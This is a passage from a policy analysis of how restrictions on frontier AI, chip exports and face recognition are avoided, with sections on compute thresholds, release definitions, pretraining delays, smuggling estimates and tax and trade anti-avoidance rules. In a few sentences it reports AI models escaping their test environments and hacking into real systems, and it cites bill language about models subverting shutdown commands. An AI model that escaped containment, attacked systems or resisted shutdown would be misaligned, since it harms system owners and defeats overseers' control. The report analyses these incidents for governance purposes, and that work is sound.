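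California's count is wider for a single company, because a developer that trains a model to just under 10^26 operations must also count the months of reinforcement learning it adds afterwards. The count is narrower when two unrelated companies work on the same model. If each puts in 6 × 10^25 operations, the model passes the threshold, but on the plain wording neither company has used enough computation to be a "frontier developer". A court might treat them as one developer if they had planned it together. The affiliate clause stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by training inside a small subsidiary, because it adds up the whole group's revenue, but it does not expressly add up the group's computation.

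Of the three legislatures, only New York's mentioned distillation, but its clause covered only expensive distillation from a model that was itself over the threshold. Muennighoff's would have been far too cheap to qualify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to follow California's law more closely.

### Do thresholds still track capability?

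A model trained with less computation can be more capable than one trained with more. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier that year. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead of scaling up the first stage of training. Epoch expected this to be temporary, since companies would scale up reinforcement learning too.

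Fixed thresholds also catch more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run, would catch a steadier 14 to 16 a year. But under a relative threshold, a model that is still dangerous drops out of the rules once someone trains one more than ten times larger.

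The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that heavy computation at the time of use could "derail" governance by training thresholds altogether. This is a fair warning for laws that use a threshold to separate dangerous models from safe ones. It is too strong for laws that use one only to identify the few companies able to build a leading model, because those companies still spend enormous sums on training.

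In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. He suggested that developers commit not to push it below agreed limits until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. In the second, reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, and perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

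A limit on loss measures the result of training, so it would catch efficient training that a compute threshold misses. But it would miss everything after pretraining. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, and Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining among the challenges. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that later training alone could make today's pretrained models outperform the best human AI researchers. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI down. This is a judgement, but if it is right, a cap on loss or pretraining compute would leave the more important stage unrestricted.

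A developer could also game the perplexity limit. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next, and a single probability of zero makes it infinite. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have the worst possible perplexity and so pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but it is harder to tell whether a company that changes how it divides text into tokens, or trains for something other than predicting the next one, is gaming the limit or just doing research. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably with a neutral body to judge such cases.

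### "Experimental", partner-only and internal use

Rules about release have to define when a release happens. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who headed the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The public had been using the model for about three weeks when Google published a short card.

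At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to be open about how they did it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Both accounts can be true, because the pledge did not specify a document or a date.

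OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, and a spokesman said it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI was interpreting the scope of its own commitment, much as Amazon interpreted "police departments". In July, xAI released Grok 4, its strongest model, without a safety report. After researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card late, in August.

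The newer laws leave less room for the word "experimental":

| Rule | Free public preview | Partner-only access | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge tied to "general availability" | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act: placing a model on the market | Covered, paid or free, if part of a commercial activity | Covered on the same terms | Mostly outside, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights |
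| California's SB 53: making a model available to a third party | Covered | Covered, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | No public report, but large developers must assess the risk and send summaries to a state office |

California's exception for evaluation deserves the most scrutiny. Developers need outsiders to test models before release, and the law should not punish that. But a company could describe a long trial with fifty paying customers as an evaluation, and someone would have to prove that evaluation was not the trial's main purpose. Limiting access to partners need not mean secrecy, since Anthropic still published a detailed safety report when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026.

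SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so disputes over those frameworks now have legal consequences. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Because developers write their own frameworks, they also choose the wording that regulators will later have to interpret.

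Internal use matters more than it did when most of these rules were written, because AI companies now use their newest models to do AI research. A model can speed up work on its successor for months before the model itself is released to the public. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on two restrictions. The company paused the "general release" of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and it limited the internal use of one frontier model while testing continued. The pause alone would have left partners and staff free to use the models.

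Even a waiting period on internal use can leak if its starting point is poorly chosen. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and the wait could run from the first, the last or any similar one. If it ran from the first, a company could start the clock early and then use a much stronger version the day the wait ended. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) therefore proposes a separate wait for each checkpoint, starting when the developer files a digital fingerprint of its weights with an auditor. Further training of the same weights would not count as use. She decided against blocking that training as well, partly because developers would respond by setting aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

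### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

A government can also act after a release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. A presidential order the same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

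The June action covered two Anthropic models, so labels such as "preview" could not exempt them. It did not cover Anthropic's less advanced models or its rivals' models, so customers who lost access could switch to either. With OpenAI, the government relied on a request, and the company initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's two models could be withdrawn only because their weights had not been published.

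### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known call for a pause on training left a similar gap. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories would not.

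At an MIT event that April, OpenAI's Sam Altman responded that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues and were "totally left out of the letter". OpenAI could therefore have complied with the exact request without changing what it was doing. In the same weeks it was connecting GPT-4 to outside software through plugins, and in November it released a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents.

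The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", and a developer cannot be sure how a model will compare until it has trained it. The limit also allowed developers behind OpenAI to catch up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had founded xAI that same month, and in November 2023 the company released its first model, Grok-1, which was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own tests. This was not strictly avoidance or evasion, since the letter bound nobody, but it shows that a company could keep to a limit on one kind of training run and still improve its product considerably.

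### Anthropic's six-week delay

By 2026, AI companies were talking about slowing down. In July, Altman said OpenAI had to pause model training after one of its models broke into outside companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

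On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wrote that the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment (how reliably they behave as their developers intend) and the security of their weights. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

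Amodei's wording was precise, but some readers took it more broadly, as they had with Amazon's pledge on Rekognition. The delay covered the first stage of training for a model that did not yet exist, but CyberScoop reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The delay did not affect the models on sale, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted that it did not cover all of Anthropic's research and development. Smaller-scale research continued, and the announcement did not rule out further reinforcement learning on existing models.

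Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers, and the AI models that help them, can spend the six weeks finding better training methods for the January run, which should therefore produce a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic loses some weeks of help from the new model, but its current models can do much of the same research in the meantime.

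The group's wider outlook makes existing models especially important. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A forecaster who thought progress depended mostly on each new pretraining run would expect a longer delay than two or three days.

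Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate also covers only the late start, and Anthropic took other steps at the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to work such as alignment. Taking people off ongoing work might slow Anthropic more than starting one run late.

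Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The modelling suggests that this shorter wait would do more than the six-week delay if the company kept it up:

| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
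| 60–90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

The late start happens once, but the waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays accumulate. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain and rest on generous assumptions, including that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

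Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time in a race between companies a few months apart, at least if the late start also delays the finished product, but it is hardly any time if the question is when AI becomes dangerous. The delay may still serve the purpose Anthropic gave, because it gives a company six more weeks to improve the security of its weights before the new weights exist. Outsiders cannot easily check that the company kept to the delay. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access like that of employees, and they would be best placed to notice an early start.

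Amodei and Lifland also disagree about halting AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is the substitution problem that Amazon's moratorium faced, with China in place of a rival vendor. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

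### "Precursor" traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban AI based on what it can do rather than on computation. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

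The first definition is broader than press accounts suggested. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, but the summary also bans one that matches it. The wording on easy modification closes the fine-tuning route, at least on paper, because a developer could not sell a model with the forbidden ability switched off if a customer could quickly switch it on. Muennighoff's 26 minutes would surely count as easy, but a month's work by specialists might not.

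The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, meaning warning signs short of superintelligence. Here a trait test differs most from a threshold, because it applies whether a developer got the trait from a huge training run, distillation or longer computation at the time of use. According to the sponsors' summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Events in 2026 support this objection, at least for cyberattacks. CyberScoop reports that models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, got out of their test environments that summer and in some cases hacked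 into real systems.

A trait test also has gaps. A developer that tests less for a trait is less likely to find it. A model may show a trait only when other software gives it tools, a memory and many copies of itself, so a test of the model alone could miss it. The bill's definition refers to AI "systems", which should help a regulator judge the model together with that software. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, which should cover internal use too.

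The bill would pause development of advanced AI until the agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. The summary does not define "advanced", so the pause could apply to a handful of developers or to hundreds. According to Cappelletti, such systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the House for the next session.

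The bill's penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. A company could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Circumventing a rule is avoidance, which is ordinarily lawful, but the bill would punish it as severely as evasion. An engineer who changed a project so that it fell just outside the definition of "advanced" would need to know whether that counted as lawful planning or as circumvention.

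## What do leaky restrictions still achieve, and what does closing them cost?

Sanders and Casar's bill would close many of the routes that narrower rules leave open, but it would also outlaw some AI that people already use. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a legislator needs to know how much a leaky rule already stops. Critics often show only that a rule leaks, which is much easier than measuring what it stops.

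### Counting what stops and what moves

A restriction's net effect is the activity that stops on the restricted route, minus the activity that moves to other routes, plus the cost and delay imposed on whoever moves. Suppose that police in Riverton's state run 1,000 face searches a year with one company's software, and that the company then stops selling to them. The next year might look like this:

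| What happened to the 1,000 searches | Number | Extra cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Police ran them with a competitor's software | 600 | $20 and two days each |
| Another agency ran them for the police | 100 | $20 and two days each |
| Nobody ran them | 300 | None |

The company blocked 1,000 searches, but 70% of them went ahead anyway. The restriction therefore prevented 300 searches, delayed the other 700 by two days each, and together made those 700 cost $14,000 more. Combining these effects into one total requires a common unit. If a search that arrives two days late is worth a fifth less to a detective, the delay is equivalent to preventing another 140 searches. But the fifth is a guess, so it is safer to report the prevented searches separately from the added expense and delay.

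The number of loopholes in a rule doesn't determine how many searches get through. This pledge has two, which together let through 700 searches, while a rule with eight would let through only 40 if police used each one five times a year. Closing a loophole can also prevent fewer searches than pass through it, because some may move elsewhere. If the competitor also stopped selling, and 400 of its 600 searches moved to the other agency, the second pledge would prevent only 200.

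Tang and Tran expect similar shifts in the market for computing power. If renting chips becomes harder while some hardware is still available, Chinese companies may buy more of it, including from smugglers. If more H200s reach China, its companies may rent less from American cloud providers.

### How many restricted chips have reached China?

Chips are easier to count than searches, and several groups have tried to count them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model based on press reports and sellers' claims to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The online listings it found averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

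The research group Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both the supply side and the demand side, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer. *Diversion and resale* (2026) first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025. The researchers discounted this total for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling. That rate was influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

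For the other end, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, as CNAS had done, and got 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, has a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The number comes from the firm's own model of where chips go, but the paper also cites public trade statistics as supporting evidence. Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China.

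That gap includes ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. They found that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines, and put the value at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. The prices are good evidence that these are AI servers, but they don't show which chip is inside. Some of the wider gap could be H200s sold under licence, which Taiwan makes and first ships to the United States for testing.

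| Estimate | Amount | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 2024 | Model based on press reports and sellers' claims |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 | Known cases, scaled up for undetected ones; sellers times sales |
| Nanos and colleagues | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not stated; published late 2026 | Tracking production and destination; trade statistics |

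Much of the difference comes from the units and dates. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so a shipment of B200s is more than twice as large in H100-equivalents as in chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted the 1.5 gigawatts to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in a smuggling case against employees of the server maker Super Micro. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that the servers in that case would need over 100 megawatts, or at least 1,250 watts a chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is at most 1.2 million chips, or about 2.1 million H100-equivalents if the mix of models was the same. This is about three times Epoch AI's median, but it may include most of another year's smuggling.

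The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI notes that the total would be very different if investigators had found 10% of it rather than 80%, and that there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer.

Even the known cases are disputed. Nvidia audited Megaspeed, its Singapore customer, and could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. The missing chips make up nearly 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China, so clearing Megaspeed would lower the estimate without overturning it.

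### What the chip controls still achieve

Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A ban can still greatly reduce a country's supply even if a large share of what remains comes from getting around it. If a country bought 1,000 chips a year before a ban and now gets 100 legally and 100 from smugglers, half of its new chips are contraband, but it gets 80% fewer than before.

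How much the controls achieved depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. Nobody can observe that, and we could not work it out from a better count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 9% of the world total. If it would otherwise have had 10%, the controls kept out only about 200,000. If it would have had 20%, they kept out about 2.4 million, nearly four times the median estimate of smuggling. Both results would be lower if they included the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out.

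Prices and shortages are more direct evidence of what leaky restrictions achieve. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and a buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money. One broker reportedly charged $103 million for hardware worth about $50 million. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026.

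Chinese developers also say that they lack computing power. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said that computing power for pretraining was the obstacle to matching models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). A company that trails its rivals has a reason to blame its hardware, and most AI developers want more chips than they have. But money does not seem to be the limit. On a podcast, The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money than computing power to spend it on (Leong 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). That would be the case if the controls were limiting them despite the leaks.

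Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The estimate already includes stockpiled and smuggled memory, so Huawei would still be short of memory even with those supplies.

The controls have probably cost Chinese developers a great deal of computing power, though nobody can say how much with any precision.

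### Did the 2020 face-recognition pledges stop anything?

There is much less evidence on the pledges by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Police had other suppliers, including Clearview AI and Veritone. But the known cases do not show that any department replaced Rekognition with Clearview, or that it bought Clearview only because of the pledges.

Answering that would take a list of the departments that used Rekognition in June 2020, a record of what each one used a year later, and a comparison with departments that had never used it. The lawsuits, contract notices and newspaper investigations that revealed the individual cases were not designed to measure this. They support only the conclusion that the pledges removed some well-known sellers from part of the market while others kept selling.

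City bans raise a similar problem. At least 13 forbidden searches are known in Austin and about a dozen in San Francisco, and there may have been more. The bans stopped nearly all searches if police would otherwise have run hundreds a year, but achieved little if police would have run only ten.

Comparing cities with and without bans can also mislead, because councils may find it easiest to pass a ban where the police hardly use the technology. If use is low after the ban, it could simply have been low already. A fair study would need search records from before the vote, both for the city and for the neighbours that might run searches on its behalf.

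### The case for keeping a rule narrow

A broad rule stops some activity that is worth protecting. If 20 of the 300 searches the pledge prevented in Riverton's state were for missing children, hardly anyone would have wanted to stop those 20. Amazon's pledge and Maine's law both make exemptions for missing people to preserve such searches, but the exemptions narrow the restrictions, and an officer could misuse either one.

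Closing a loophole can also burden people who never used it. Several experts whom Tang and Tran consulted said cloud providers would need a monitoring threshold ten times lower to catch a customer who splits a large computing job across ten clusters. A tenth of the November 2026 threshold would be 1,200,000 TPP, or 75 H100s, which a start-up might rent.

To detect a job split across accounts, providers would have to compare the accounts' timing, payments and identities. Tang and Tran expect these checks to affect mainly lawful users, such as academics and young companies. Other experts in the group replied that ordinary research uses far less computing power than frontier training, so a well-chosen threshold could exempt most customers.

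The November rule has already disrupted some lawful trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro could not deliver servers already on order there, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some of those orders were presumably for customers with no link to China. The disruption may ease once BIS starts issuing licences.

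A narrow rule is also easier to pass. Cappelletti reported that Congress had struggled to agree even on AI rules much less sweeping than the Sanders–Casar bill. Casar has since proposed what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and said on a podcast in November that it might even win Republican support.

Some natural allies also want less than the full bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes the bill's permanent, unilateral ban. He wrote before the sponsors released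 the full proposal.

### "Precursor" traits and today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects to the breadth of the bill's ban on "precursor" traits. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, including for use inside a company.

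When they introduced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models could already automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities, so by their account current frontier models would be illegal. Lawyers could argue about whether the doubling of research speed that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but *Reason* points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which makes an uncertain boundary more dangerous for engineers.

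In September, before Reason published its critique, Casar, a sponsor of the bill, told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Limiting the pause helps a hospital's scan-reading software, but it does not address Reason's point, because the bill's separate ban on certain traits applies to any system that shows one.

Sanders and Casar offer a better answer in their summary. They give the agency a role in removing dangerous capabilities, which implies that a developer could keep a model once it had removed them. Removal would be easiest for a narrow skill, such as helping to design a weapon. It would be much harder for the ability to automate research, which draws on the same coding and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

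The sponsors might also accept Reason's reading and defend it. Sanders argued that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. If the sponsors do intend to cover today's models, the dispute is more about policy than drafting. The skinny bill would not avoid the drafting problem. When asked how his narrower ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

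### Does a leaky rule get in the way of a better one?

One objection to narrow rules is that a leaky rule can be worse than none, because the public thinks the problem is solved and legislators move on. There is some evidence for the effect on the public. Many people read Amazon's post as a complete halt, and some mistook Anthropic's six-week training delay for a pause on releasing its latest model, although forecasters put the delay's effect on dangerous capabilities at two to three days. People who think a restriction is broader than it is have little reason to ask for a stronger one.

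The evidence for the second half is weaker. Congress never wrote the rules that Amazon had hoped for, and the pledge may have reduced the pressure to do so. But according to Cappelletti, Congress has done little about AI, including in areas where no company made a pledge, so it might well have done nothing about police face recognition even without the pledge.

With the chip controls, however, leaks led to tighter rules. BIS tightened the controls in 2023 after studying the chips that fell outside the 2022 limits, and later acted against the H20 and foreign rentals. Each leak gave officials a reason and some evidence for the next rule. The process was slow, since BIS took three years to restrict foreign rentals after first asking the public about them.

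Outsiders could study the chip leaks because they had customs records, company accounts and published specifications. A company that pledges to stop selling to the police usually holds the sales records itself, and it decides what its pledge means. The charge that a leaky rule misleads the public is therefore more serious for company pledges than for export controls.

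## How can restrictions be drafted to resist avoidance?

BIS restricted each workaround for its chip controls only after companies had used it. Tax, trade, drug and sanctions authorities had the same problem decades earlier, and some adopted rules to cover workarounds that nobody had invented yet. Many of these rules rely on an anti-avoidance clause, which extends a restriction to arrangements whose purpose or effect is to escape it.

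### Tax: looking past the form of a deal

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. *GAAR in 2024 and Beyond* (MacDonald, 2024) lists the conditions in the original version: the transaction must save tax, saving tax must be its main purpose, and granting the saving must defeat the purpose of the provisions that produce it. The tax authority can then refuse a saving that the wording of the law allows. According to a passage quoted in Gowling WLG's *Budget 2023 GAAR amendments*, the drafters hoped to avoid passing a new law every time someone marketed a scheme.

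The best-known recent case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling drug research company had about C$90 million of unused losses but expected no profits to set them against. Under Canadian law, such losses generally become unusable once someone takes control of the company and changes its business. Matco, a venture capital firm, therefore bought in without acquiring a majority of the votes, but still gained enough influence to turn the company into an investment business. The company then used the old losses to shelter its new profits from tax. The court ruled seven to one that Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control, and the company lost its deductions.

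The tax lawyer Steve Suarez, writing in the same newsletter as MacDonald, describes a later case in which an investor held more than 99% of a company's equity but stopped just short of legal control. The company lost that case too. A similar rule would probably have caught the British "orphan subsidiaries" of the 1980s, and it might catch a blacklisted company that keeps 49% of a subsidiary and the right to choose its directors.

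Courts have considered the Canadian rule in almost 500 decisions, and the government has won about half of them. This suggests that outcomes are hard to predict, though the figure leaves out schemes that people abandoned for fear of the rule. Judges disagreed in the Deans Knight case, where the Tax Court and one Supreme Court judge thought the deal acceptable. In 2024 Canada widened the rule to cover transactions where saving tax is only "one of the main purposes", and added a penalty, generally 25% of the tax avoided, for people who do not disclose the deal. MacDonald objects that the penalty treats borderline cases the same as clear abuse.

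Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, uses a narrower test. It covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must show that no reasonable person could defend the scheme, which is harder than persuading judges that they would not defend it themselves. It must also consult an advisory panel before it takes final action, under the terms of reference in HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* (2018).

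By June 2022 the panel had published 19 opinions, and the authority had applied them in more than 3,700 notices to taxpayers, many of whom had presumably bought the same schemes. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) complains that at least 80% of the opinions concerned contrived pay arrangements, so they offer little guidance to other taxpayers on where the limit lies. The narrow test also lets some avoidance through. In the first opinion in a taxpayer's favour, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the panel found the scheme reasonable even though it accepted that the scheme exploited a shortcoming in the law and ran against the law's policy.

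### Trade: small alterations and assembly next door

Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell in the United States below what officials consider fair value. Countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies. An order imposing either one names a product and a country, so an exporter can avoid the duty by changing the product slightly or finishing it somewhere else. Since 1988, U.S. law has let the Commerce Department extend an order to goods "altered in form or appearance in minor respects", goods that undergo only minor assembly in a third country or the United States, and products developed after the original investigation began.

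When a product has been altered, the department considers its physical characteristics, buyers' expectations, uses, sales channels and the cost of the change. It does not have to prove why the exporter made the change. A Mexican steelmaker, Deacero, exported rod 4.75 millimetres across when the order covered 5.00 to 19.00 millimetres, much as Nvidia's H20 fell 1.3% below a limit. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the range did not prevent the department from treating the thinner rod as an altered version of the product the order covered. But in an earlier case, over steel pipe, the same court had ruled that the department cannot add a product that the order expressly excludes. Dunn, Shookman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circumvention, Evasion, and Enforcement of Antidumping and Countervailing Orders* that a stated range only implies that other sizes are excluded, which is not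 an express exclusion.

When a product is assembled abroad, the department usually compares the work done in the third country with the whole production process. A steel company in the United Arab Emirates coated Chinese steel and sold it to American buyers. The company argued that its plant was a substantial operation, but the coating added little to the finished steel's value, and the courts upheld the department's finding of circumvention.

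Dunn and colleagues counted 117 preliminary or final determinations from 1988 to August 2024, of which 91 found circumvention. More than half of the 117 date from 2019 or later. The power works in the sense that the department uses it and usually finds circumvention, but its largest recent case shows how slow the process can be.

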